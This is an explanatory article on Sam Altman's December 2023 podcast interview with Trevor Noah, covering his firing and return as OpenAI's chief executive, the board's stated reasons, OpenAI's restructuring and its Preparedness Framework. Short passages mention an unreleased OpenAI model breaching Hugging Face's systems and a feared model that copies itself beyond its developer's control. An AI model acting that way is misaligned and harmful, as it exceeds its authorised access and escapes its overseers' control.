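# Sam Altman's interview on Trevor Noah's What Now? podcast, December 2023

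## What was the interview, and what did Altman say about being fired?

On 7 December 2023, the comedian Trevor Noah released a long interview on his podcast *What Now?* with Sam Altman, the chief executive of the artificial intelligence company OpenAI. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI's board had fired Altman without warning, then agreed within five days to take him back. Noah asked him about those days, and they then discussed whether people can trust OpenAI, how dangerous AI might become and what it could do to jobs.

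Noah, who is South African, hosted *The Daily Show*, an American satirical news programme, from 2015 to 2022. He launched *What Now?* with the streaming company Spotify in November 2023, so Altman was one of his earliest guests. Altman, then 38, had dropped out of Stanford University to start a company and later ran Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that funds and coaches start-ups. He helped found OpenAI in 2015 and had been its chief executive since 2019.

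### The five days in November

OpenAI began as a nonprofit laboratory with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI is a system about as capable as people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary. To fund its research, OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit in 2019, and Microsoft invested billions of dollars in it. In November 2022 the company released ChatGPT, a chatbot that gained 100 million users within two months. A year later investors valued the business at $80 billion or more.

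In 2023 the nonprofit's board, not the investors, governed OpenAI's profit-making company, and it owed its duty to the mission, whatever that meant for shareholders. The independent directors held no shares in OpenAI, and Microsoft had no seat on the board. The bylaws let a majority of the directors remove any other director without notice or a formal meeting. After three resignations earlier that year, a majority meant four people out of six. The six included Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who chaired the board. The other four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. These four, the old board, fired Altman.

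OpenAI's board removed Altman at about noon, California time, on Friday 17 November. OpenAI (2023) announced that a board review had concluded he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the directors in their work. The announcement gave no other reason and no example of anything he had hidden or misstated.

Brockman, who was to give up the chair but keep his post, resigned the day Altman was fired, as did senior researchers. Talks over the weekend about bringing Altman back failed. On Sunday the directors replaced their first interim chief executive, the technology chief Mira Murati, with Emmett Shear, who used to run the video-streaming site Twitch. On Monday Microsoft offered Altman and his allies their own research group, and 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed and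 apologised for his part in the firing. On Tuesday night OpenAI announced an "agreement in principle" for Altman's return, according to 404 Media's *OpenAI Announces Sam Altman Is Returning as CEO With a 'New Board'*. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, would chair the new board, joined by the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers and D'Angelo, who stayed on from the old board.

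The directors used the legal power that nonprofit control gave them to fire Altman as chief executive. But they could not stop the staff from following him to Microsoft, which was ready to hire them. The firing also put at risk a share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

OpenAI formally reinstated Altman on 29 November, Metz (2023) reported in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO*. In messages to staff that day, Altman and Taylor announced plans for a larger board, changes to the governance structure, a non-voting observer from Microsoft and an independent review of the affair. Neither Altman nor Brockman got his board seat back at that point.

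### The episode

Noah and Altman talked on camera across a simple wooden table, in what they implied was OpenAI's office, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sam Altman tells Trevor Noah what he really thinks about his ouster*. The article described the conversation as amiable throughout and gave its running time as an hour and 15 minutes. Podcast directories list 79 minutes for What Now? with Trevor Noah's *Sam Altman* and 81 minutes for the show's *Sam Altman Speaks Out About What Happened at OpenAI* (2023), a video version. Advertisements probably account for the difference.

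The friendly tone suited the programme. *What Now?* is a weekly chat show whose guests include celebrities, athletes and Noah's own friends, and its makers promise "the kinds of conversations that happen behind the scenes" in the blurb for Josplay's *What Now? with Trevor Noah*. Noah, a comedian rather than a technology reporter, was talking to a guest he liked and had no business story to break.

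Neither the podcast's listings nor the press reports give a recording date. The episode's description says OpenAI had reinstated Altman "just 12 days ago", but 7 December was about 16 days after the deal for his return and eight days after the formal reinstatement. The formal reinstatement came 12 days after the firing, so the description's writer may have confused the two intervals. Or the count may run from the deal to a recording on about 3 December. That date is harder to reconcile with the conversation, in which Noah brought up *Time* magazine's choice of Altman as its CEO of the Year. *CEO of the Year 2023* (Bajekal, 2023) announced the choice only on 6 December, though Noah could have heard about it beforehand.

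The Los Angeles Times accurately called the episode "one of his first major interviews" since his return. At least two others came before it. The Verge interviewed Altman and Murati at the time of his formal reinstatement, and he spoke to *Time* on 30 November. Four days after Noah's episode, he appeared at a conference in Atlanta, where he apologised to the audience for being worn down. Pringle (2023), in *Sam Altman says he doesn’t mind being humanity’s lightning rod*, described this as his first in-person public appearance since getting his job back.

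PC Gamer's *Triumphant OpenAI CEO spends a whole interview dodging questions* reports that the first five questions in Altman's earlier interview with The Verge were more or less all about why the board had fired him, and that he answered none of them. Noah asked easier questions, about where Altman was when the news came and what he was going through.

### What Altman told Noah

Altman was in Las Vegas for the Formula One Grand Prix, though he told Noah that he never got to watch any racing that weekend. The board fired him on a video call, which he took in his hotel room with no idea what it was about. He had five to ten minutes' notice before the decision took effect.

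The Mammoth Times' *OpenAI's Sam Altman opens up about shock firing*, a syndicated story that seems to have come from Fox Business, gives the fullest account of what came next. Altman said it "felt like a dream". He was upset but mostly confused, "in a fog, in a haze". Within half an hour, so many people had messaged him that iMessage stopped working on his iPhone. When it recovered, it delivered messages late and marked them all as read. Everyone was calling, including Microsoft. Colleagues were resigning, and people were writing to say they would work with him wherever he went.

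Altman said he was not yet thinking about returning to OpenAI. He told himself he could keep working on AGI in some other way. He tried to stay supportive of the company while finding out what had happened to him, and flew home to California to meet people and plan his next step. He spent that night in one conversation after another and hardly slept.

Then, on the Saturday morning, "a couple of the board members" rang and asked whether he would like to talk about coming back. He told Noah that he had "really complicated feelings about that", but eventually found it clarifying to realise that he did want to return. He had told The Verge the same story a week earlier in stronger terms, saying that his first reaction to the call was "defiance", that he was "hurt and angry", and that he needed a few minutes to get past his ego. The call is the most important part of the account because it makes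 the return the directors' idea, less than a day after they had declared that they no longer had confidence in him. The two versions agree on this, but both come from Altman, so their agreement shows little more than that he was telling a settled story. He did not name the callers in the passages that the press reported.

Altman called the experience "very painful" and said the way it was handled felt "super unfair". The only thing he could compare it with was his father's death, which had also come without warning, though he said the death was much worse. After his father died, he had so much to sort out that about a week passed before he could stop and take in what had happened, and he felt something similar now. "I'm still a little bit in shock," he said, and he expected to have more feelings about it once he had time. When Noah remarked that the firing seemed to have taken a toll, Altman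 replied that he would bounce back, but that it would be strange to go through such a thing and not be affected.

These remarks are much rawer than Altman's message to staff on 29 November, and give a better idea of how sore he was. In the message he thanked Toner and McCauley for their effort to reach a solution, and wrote that he had "zero ill will" towards Sutskever. The two accounts don't contradict each other. A returning chief executive has reasons to be gracious when writing to a company that has just been through a revolt, and Altman could hold no grudge against Sutskever while thinking that all four directors had behaved badly.

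Near the end of the interview, Noah asked Altman to remember how being fired felt while building a technology that may put many people out of work. Altman then said that early that Saturday, unable to sleep, he had written himself a note asking what he could learn that would make him better when other people went through something similar and blamed him, as he was then blaming the board. He said the empathy he had gained, along with a "recompilation of values", was "a blessing in disguise", though it came "at a painful cost".

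The reports of the interview, some of which quote Altman at length, include nothing from him about the board's charge that he had not been candid with it. He complained about how the firing was handled, which was certainly abrupt. But an employer can have a good reason to dismiss someone and still do it clumsily, and a listener who knew only this interview could not tell whether that had happened here.

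He did have grounds for keeping quiet, since the new board had promised a review and he had told The Verge that he wanted to let it proceed without interfering. BGR's *Sam Altman Won't Explain Why OpenAI Fired Him* reports that Murati went a little further in that interview, saying the events had nothing to do with AI safety. On 8 December, the day after Noah released the episode, Taylor announced that two lawyers from the firm WilmerHale, Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin, would conduct the review. If Altman had argued his case on a popular podcast that week, he might have seemed to be pressuring them. He still told Noah's audience that the process was unfair.

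The old board also said nothing beyond its one sentence about candour, so at first Altman's was the only first-hand account of the weekend that most people heard. Toner gave hers in May 2024, saying that all four directors had stopped believing what Altman told them (Fortune, 2024).

### How the press received it

News sites covered the episode quickly, some within hours. They mostly quoted from it but chose different headlines.

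The Los Angeles Times opened with the "blessing in disguise" remark and made five numbered points: the call in Las Vegas, the hard feelings, the parallel with people who lose their jobs to AI, Altman's continuing faith in the technology despite its risks, and his kind words about Taylor Swift, who had beaten him to *Time*'s Person of the Year. The risks took up only part of the fourth point. It explained under the second point how a nonprofit board came to have power over a for-profit company, which readers needed to know to understand the rest. It is the fullest and most balanced of the reports, but three of its five points are about what the firing was like for Altman.

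Fortune had the most serious angle. Mollman (2023), in *Sam Altman says being fired as OpenAI CEO will help him*, led with the sleepless note and Noah's appeal, then devoted much of the story to forecasts of job losses that other people, including the investor Vinod Khosla and Elon Musk, had made elsewhere. Mollman did not mention catastrophic risk and touched on nonprofit control only in a passing reference to the "nonprofit board" that fired Altman.

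Futurism's *Sam Altman Got So Many Texts After Being Fired* (Tangermann, 2023) focused on the iMessage failure, and contained almost nothing on safety or governance beyond a line of speculation about why the board acted. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Opens Up About His Painful Firing From OpenAI* (2023) also opened with the flood of messages, and padded its second half with quotations from *Time*. In India, The Statesman's *How OpenAI fired Sam Altman while blindsiding Satya Nadella* began with the confusion and the malfunctioning iPhone, then summarised The New Yorker's reporting on how Microsoft had taken the news. The trade site Storyboard18 opened with a joke about the phone. The Mammoth Times story was personal throughout, mentioning AGI only once or twice and wrongly expanding it as "advanced general intelligence".

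Most people who heard about the interview through the news learned that Altman's messages had stopped working, but few learned what he thought could go badly wrong with AI. Editors chose that emphasis. The episode's description promised a discussion of ChatGPT's release, Altman's hopes for the technology and its "potential for evil if not governed properly", and Noah asked him for his nightmare scenario. But people wanted to know about the firing, and the story of the broken phone was easy to picture and required no understanding of OpenAI's legal structure.

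The episode received little serious commentary. Noah advertised it by jokingly introducing Altman as OpenAI's "newest and most promising CEO". The closest thing to a judgement of Noah's questioning came from a Los Angeles Times reporter, who called his closing remark about jobs "friendly but pointed". One could object that Noah let Altman describe an injustice without asking what the other side's complaint had been, though The Verge's experience suggests that he would not have got an answer.

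Critics have been sharper about Altman's manner in other interviews, or in interviews generally. Writing in PC Gamer about his interview with The Verge, Rich Stanton accused him of one "champion dodge" after another and thought he sounded like a talking AI. Some people who follow AI safety closely complain more broadly that he tends to answer specific questions with generalities or statements of values, and that what he says shifts with the audience. Others in the same circles have asked for specific examples. They point out that a man with complicated views may honestly express different parts of them on different days, which is a lesser fault than having no consistent view. Only a comparison of his exact words over time could settle which is true of Altman.

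## Have his account of the firing and his case for trusting OpenAI held up?

Altman's description of his own weekend has mostly held up. His complaint about how the board treated him has too, because the lawyers who later reviewed the firing agreed that the directors had acted hastily and without hearing him. But he didn't tell Noah's listeners why the directors had stopped trusting him, and Toner and Sutskever have since given detailed reasons. His assurances about OpenAI's mission are harder to test, since some concern motives.

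### What did the directors think he had done?

Toner gave the first detailed account of the board's reasons in May 2024, on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, quotes her as saying that Altman had spent years "withholding information, misrepresenting things that were happening at the company", and sometimes "outright lying to the board". Her main examples concerned the launch of ChatGPT, an investment fund, OpenAI's safety processes and Altman's behaviour after she published a research paper. She had been on the board since 2021 and had first-hand knowledge of the events, but she was also defending a decision that had led to her losing her seat.

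Toner's ChatGPT example drew the headlines, though it is one of her weaker ones. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said. She must have meant the outside directors, because Brockman and Sutskever helped run the company. OpenAI released the chatbot as a research preview and did not foresee its success, so Altman may have thought the launch too small to report. A chief executive should still tell the board about a public release. Toner's complaint was that Altman kept leaving things out and always had an innocuous explanation.

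The OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, matters more. Toner said Altman had not told the board that he owned it, even as he presented himself as an independent director. Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter who wrote a book about OpenAI, found the same thing. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* (2025), a summary of her reporting by the education company DeepLearning.AI, the fund held $175 million and its ownership surprised the directors. Altman said he did not benefit from the fund, but even if that is true, the directors could not assess a conflict of interest they did not know about.

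In remarks Marcus quotes in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*, Toner said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. Hagey describes a specific case in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in March 2023. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Altman also did not mention that Microsoft had run a trial of GPT-4 in India before the committee cleared it. The claim about the three enhancements is the most damaging of the specific charges because records could confirm or refute it. But Toner made the discovery herself, so Hagey's account does not fully independently support hers.

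Toner's last example began with a paper she co-wrote in October 2023, which compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with that of its rival Anthropic. She said Altman then lied to other directors to try to get her off the board. Sutskever testified that he had found the article "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and that he had at one point supported asking her to leave. Altman therefore had a defensible reason for wanting her gone, and one of the four people who fired him had shared it, but that does not answer the charge that he lied. In March 2024 Altman apologised for how he had dealt with a former director, saying he could have shown "more grace and care", but he did not admit to deceiving anyone.

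When Toner spoke out, Taylor said he was disappointed that she kept returning to these issues. He cited the outcome of the company's review and the employees' support for Altman, and did not dispute her examples.

### The 52-page memo

Sutskever's testimony is the most useful evidence to emerge since the interview, because it shows what evidence the directors had and how little of it they had checked. He gave it on 1 October 2025 in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who accused the company of betraying its nonprofit mission. The published extracts in *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* describe a 52-page memo he sent to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo before the firing. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever testified that he believed this at the time and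 thought dismissing Altman was the right response.

He had financial reasons to be gentler on Altman. He still owned a stake in OpenAI, which had grown in value since he left in 2024, and he believed the company was probably paying his legal fees. Running a competing laboratory, Safe Superintelligence, may have given him a motive to criticize Altman, but as an OpenAI shareholder he had little to gain by calling him a liar.

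The memo's evidence was weaker than its length suggests. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever "fully believed" what she told him. He also wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but he never asked Lightcap about it. Toner later made a similar claim in public. Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, denied that the firm had fired Altman and said he had asked Altman to choose between running Y Combinator and running OpenAI.

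In another passage, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about what a colleague, Jason Kwon, thought about sending a new model to the safety committee. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether the model had gone through the committee. When asked why he had not approached the people named in the memo, he said it "didn't occur to me". He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" but no facts that changed his view of that episode. At least one accusation did come from his own experience. He said Altman had told him and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run.

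Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, so it is hard to treat the firing as a sudden quarrel over Toner's paper. He had waited until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly" with Altman. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he testified at the trial in May 2026 to gathering evidence for the board for about a year. In his deposition, he described a less organised effort. He rejected the word "planning" because removing Altman had not seemed feasible, and he collected the screenshots after one or more of the outside directors asked for them.

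Toner also testified, by video, that the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, with "no one single cause". Altman rejected this picture under questioning from Musk's lawyer (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). The jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits of his complaint (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims (OPB, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*). Altman kept his job, and no court has decided whether he misled his board.

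A month before the trial, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long investigation of Altman in *The New Yorker*. They drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal memos, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. Some of the documents came from Sutskever and others from Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the reporters describing the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Amodei may be biased, since he now runs OpenAI's chief rival. But he left almost three years before the firing, so his complaints cannot have grown out of Toner's dispute with Altman or Murati's screenshots.

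### Was the firing unfair?

Altman told Noah that the way he was fired was unfair, and there is good evidence for this. The law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary of its findings that OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important partners, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer its concerns. Sutskever agreed that the directors had rushed, and blamed their inexperience.

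The directors had a reason for the secrecy. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". A board that distrusts its chief executive may well have to meet without him, but OpenAI's directors could still have talked to the witnesses named in the memo and prepared an explanation that employees would find convincing.

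The lawyers who conducted the review also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and the new board expressed full confidence in him. But the lawyers concluded that the old directors had acted within their broad discretion and that their public statement had accurately given their reasons. These findings do not establish that Altman had been candid. The summary of the review attributes the firing to a "breakdown in trust" but leaves out what caused it.

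The review never produced a written report, according to Tech Brew's summary of the *New Yorker* investigation. The public therefore has to rely on a short account published by OpenAI, whose chief executive was under review.

The lawyers found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. That is consistent with Toner's account, since she had also denied that a technical advance had frightened the board. She accused Altman of giving the directors false information, some of it about safety processes, and a board can dismiss someone for that without believing that any product is dangerous.

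Altman's supporters can also cite the staff letter, which almost every employee signed. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, he argued that the signatories had shown commitment to the mission by being willing to give up shares that made up most of their wealth. Pringle (2024) notes in *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was ‘wild’* that Microsoft had offered to match the pay of anyone who followed him, so the risk was smaller than he implied. Bringing him back was also the surest way to protect their shares.

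A better reason for caution is that Murati's name came first on the letter and Sutskever's was close behind. Sutskever had written the memo, and Murati had supplied most of its evidence. He testified that he signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed. The letter shows that employees wanted Altman back, and many no doubt admired him, but it doesn't show that everyone who signed trusted him.

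### How Altman has told the story since

Altman's account of the firing has stayed the same in outline. At Davos, six weeks after Noah's episode, he again said that he had not thought of returning until directors called him the morning after he was fired. He was already tired of the subject and asked whether the interviewer really wanted to spend the time on "the soap opera". Anna Makanju, an OpenAI vice-president appearing with him, added that the company had brought him back because employees pressed for it. Her version fits the rest of that week's events better than the idea that the directors simply changed their minds on Saturday.

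By March 2024, Altman was talking more about the aftermath. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, he described a "fugue state" and a wish to crawl into a cave, which is close to the shock he described to Noah.

Altman expressed his anger later, in a January 2025 interview with Bloomberg. He said that the directors had asked him almost immediately to come back, and that he was angriest when they instead announced Shear as chief executive. He called this "real deception", according to Quartz. The press reports of Noah's interview contain nothing about that reversal, though it would explain some of the hurt he showed there. He was more generous about the directors' motives. In *OpenAI #10*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying, also in January 2025, that the old board had been "genuine in their level of conviction and concern" about AGI.

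Sutskever testified in his deposition that on the Saturday or Sunday of that weekend, the directors also discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Altman did not mention this to Noah and may not have known about it. Sutskever said that he opposed the proposal, that Toner was the most supportive, and that the talks were extremely brief. If Sutskever's memory is right, the board was looking for any way to resolve the crisis when it invited Altman to discuss a return, so Altman had less reason to take the call as an admission that the firing was wrong.

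Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI #16* that the *New Yorker* account contradicts Altman's claim that he at first accepted the firing. If Mowshowitz is right, Altman was less passive than he seemed in the interview, where he gave Noah the impression that he had begun to think about other work until the directors called. The directors' call is not in doubt. In the same essay, Mowshowitz, who is often harsh about Altman's candour, finds Altman's account of his falling-out with Musk more believable than Musk's.

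### Profit, capital and control

Noah also asked why anyone should trust a company that had started as a charity and was now worth billions. Altman replied that OpenAI needed capital to pursue its mission, that its governance had to improve, and that he did not think profit would "ever be our primary motivator".

He was right that OpenAI needed more capital than donations were likely to supply. Pringle noted that Microsoft had reportedly put more than $13 billion into the company by January 2024. OpenAI raised another $40 billion in 2025, then the largest funding round for any AI company, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. But people who invest that much expect large returns, which makes it harder for OpenAI to put profit second.

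The best evidence of whether Altman meant what he said about motives in 2023 comes from that year or earlier. According to Tech Brew, Amodei's notes concern a promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with another laboratory, and help it, if that laboratory came close to building AGI safely first. Amodei made this promise his main safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. As the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft had gained a veto over any merger with such a laboratory. If the notes are accurate, Altman knew four years before he spoke to Noah that raising capital could weaken the mission's safeguards, though he could still have believed the bargain was worth it.

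Altman acknowledged that the structure might change. BGR reported that just after his return he said, "Clearly our governance structure had a problem." At Davos he promised that OpenAI would "never be a traditional company", but added that the board should consider other arrangements. A listener in 2023 had no grounds to think he was promising to keep nonprofit control exactly as it was.

The new board made some of the improvements Altman had mentioned. In March 2024 it adopted a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. It also returned Altman to the board and appointed three directors with experience of running large organisations: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, formerly of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, formerly of Sony; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart. They had the experience that Sutskever thought the old board lacked,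 but none was an AI researcher or, like Toner, a specialist in AI policy, so they were less equipped than the old board to challenge Altman on technical questions.

Two months later it emerged that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and that he had not known about the clause but should have. Whether or not he knew, former employees had a strong financial reason to keep quiet when he asked Noah's audience for trust. Hetzner reported that Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team, was one of the few who spoke out. When he left that May, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Brockman replied with thanks and an account of the company's strategy.

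In October 2025 OpenAI completed a larger change, turning its profit-making company into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors and received a stake of about 26 per cent. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest. In exchange, the nonprofit gave up its claim to all profits above the old limits on investors' returns. Altman told the court in 2026 that years of hard work had created an "extremely large charity", which is true in financial terms.

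The nonprofit still has legal control, but the directors who exercise it have changed. When the restructuring closed, nearly the same people sat on the nonprofit's board and the company's. Olson (2026) argues in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending* that the new directors press the company harder to deliver returns and that there is "little chance of another dramatic termination". By May 2026, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, about ten times its valuation in the 2023 share sale, and it was preparing to go public. Toner and McCauley had written in 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They were hardly neutral, but the fate of the board that tried to use its power supports their claim.

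Altman's finances have also come under scrutiny. He confirmed at the trial that he has an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to him that month, concerned that he might have used OpenAI to raise the value of other companies he holds stakes in. The letter asked for documents and a briefing but made no finding against him.

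## What did he say about AGI and its dangers, and how does it look now?

Noah also asked Altman what AGI would be like and how it might go wrong. Altman expected people to get used to it quickly and wanted it to arrive in stages. He made an exception for a few dangers too serious to let happen even once. AI has mostly arrived in stages, as he expected. Of the dangers, hacking has come closest to what he described. By the end of 2026, he was asking for limits on how capable AI should become.

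### A series of tools

Altman gave COVID and reports of UFOs as examples of how fast people adapt. Within weeks in 2020, billions of people changed how they worked and met. In 2023 a former intelligence officer told the US Congress that the government had recovered alien craft, and most people carried on as before.

Neither example is very comforting. People did adapt to COVID, but they weren't ready for it, and millions died. Most of those who shrugged off the UFO reports didn't believe them, and nothing in their lives depended on whether the reports were true.

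Altman told Noah that AGI should not be built "in secret in a lab". OpenAI's alternative is iterative deployment, which means releasing successively stronger models so that society can adapt and faults show up early. He thought this might be the best decision the company had made. The policy accompanied a change in OpenAI's expectations. The company had once imagined AGI arriving all at once, but by 2023 it expected a series of improving tools.

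The case for the policy is practical. A laboratory can only test for the problems its staff think of, and millions of users will soon find others. If each model is only somewhat stronger than the last, its faults are more likely to be small enough to fix. Schools, courts and legislatures can write better rules for something they have tried. The public also gets some say, which it couldn't have if it didn't know the technology existed.

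Altman has kept to this reasoning. In May 2024, he and Brockman replied to Leike that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI and that "empirical understanding" could help. Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* called their statement long-winded and vague, but took it to mean that a company learns most about safety while developing a product. In August 2026, Altman told the podcaster David Senra that "society and the model will evolve together", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

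He was right about the series of tools. Three years on, there is a long list of models but no agreed date on which AGI arrived. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, compared AI to electricity reaching rural America in the 1920s, which greatly changed daily life but did not reach every household overnight. The comparison fits mathematics less well. Five months later an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had worked on since 1859, and Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, wrote that this left the field in disarray.

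The main objection to iterative deployment is that releases also speed up competition. Each one shows rivals what is possible and investors what can make money. After ChatGPT came out, much larger companies rushed to compete. If every release brings the next one forward, people have less time to adapt to each, when the policy was meant to give them that time.

Altman could answer that others would have built these systems anyway, and that a secret race would be worse than a public one. In July 2025 he told another comedian, Theo Von, that if OpenAI did not move quickly, someone else would. Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity* that he described the competition as a race over the values that would guide AI, as well as over money. He may be right about his rivals, but they can all say the same about OpenAI, and then every company moves faster than it would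 choose to without competitors.

Iterative deployment also doesn't help with a model that causes trouble before its release, because users can't warn OpenAI about a model they haven't used. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Planes, medicines and the exceptions

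Noah asked whether anyone could make AI completely safe. According to the Los Angeles Times, Altman replied that safety is a balance of risks and benefits. People board planes even though some crash, and take medicines even though some have side effects. On this view, no technology is ever completely safe. Society negotiates a threshold for what counts as safe enough, and will do the same for AI. Altman also said, "I think things will go really wrong with AI."

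Altman then distinguished existential risks from others, saying that society has to prevent them rather than negotiate over them. He named three: engineered pathogens, hacking beyond human ability, and a model that copies itself beyond its developer's control.

The comparison with aircraft is weaker than it sounds, because learning from accidents doesn't help if the first one is the catastrophe to be prevented. Flying became safe largely because investigators studied one crash after another, in which thousands of people died, and manufacturers and regulators changed their designs and rules in response.

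Altman anticipated this, which is why he made his exceptions. But his argument depends on being able to tell the two kinds of risk apart in advance, and a single model can pose both. A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software for the bank to fix can also find that flaw for a thief. OpenAI can't release only the useful half of that ability, though it can restrict who uses the model and monitor what they do with it.

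OpenAI's leaders decide when its models are safe enough, whereas a drug company has to persuade an outside regulator before it sells a medicine. Airline passengers also choose to board the plane, but someone who dies in an engineered pandemic may never have used ChatGPT.

A defender of the analogy could say that airlines learn from near misses as well as from crashes. AI has had near misses too. After the summer's incidents and its tests of a forthcoming model, Astra, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold, according to Axios. The defence is reasonable if small accidents come before large ones and companies report the small ones and stop work in response. That is more plausible for hacking, where attackers start with weak targets, than for a pathogen, where there may be no warning.

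Altman also told Noah that people who want to discuss only the present harms of AI "are wrong". Those people have a case, because talk of extinction can draw attention away from biased or fraudulent uses of AI that hurt people now, and it makes the product sound impressive. But Altman was objecting to leaving out future harms, and events since then have supported his view. AI hacking was largely a forecast in 2023 and had become a present harm by the autumn of 2026.

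### OpenAI's rules and the people who applied them

On 18 December 2023, eleven days after the episode, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release or develop further. It covered the dangers Altman had named to Noah, as well as persuasion. Under the framework, a Preparedness team would test models, forecast risks and report to a Safety Advisory Group. So OpenAI was already acting on Altman's exceptions when he spoke.

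OpenAI loosened some of the rules in April 2025 and tightened others. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to such harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards during development. The advisory group makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide.

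Under the old rules, OpenAI would not release a model that posed more than a "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that it would now consider releasing a high-risk model if it had taken steps to reduce the danger, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI's own wording is more guarded. It says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but first it must confirm that the risks have changed, say publicly what it is doing, and judge that it is not meaningfully adding to the overall danger. It must also keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's. These are real conditions, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. OpenAI's own policy also now gives some support to the competition objection to iterative deployment, because a rival's release can change the company's safety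 threshold.

Outside readers disagreed about the revision, and some had mixed views. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an essay published soon afterwards, described the new version as clearer than the original and praised its attention to misaligned models used inside the company. But the essay concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI had not stated how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

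OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework, preferring to handle it through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. Mowshowitz was not convinced, and recalled in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the original had a Critical threshold for a model able to talk almost anyone into acting on a belief. Altman seems to have had a similar worry. Six months after the revision, he told the economist Tyler Cowen in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025) that accidental persuasion by AI troubled him more than an intentional takeover. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, covers manipulation again but describes the company's approach as "exploratory". By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework again because its models were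 reaching the thresholds.

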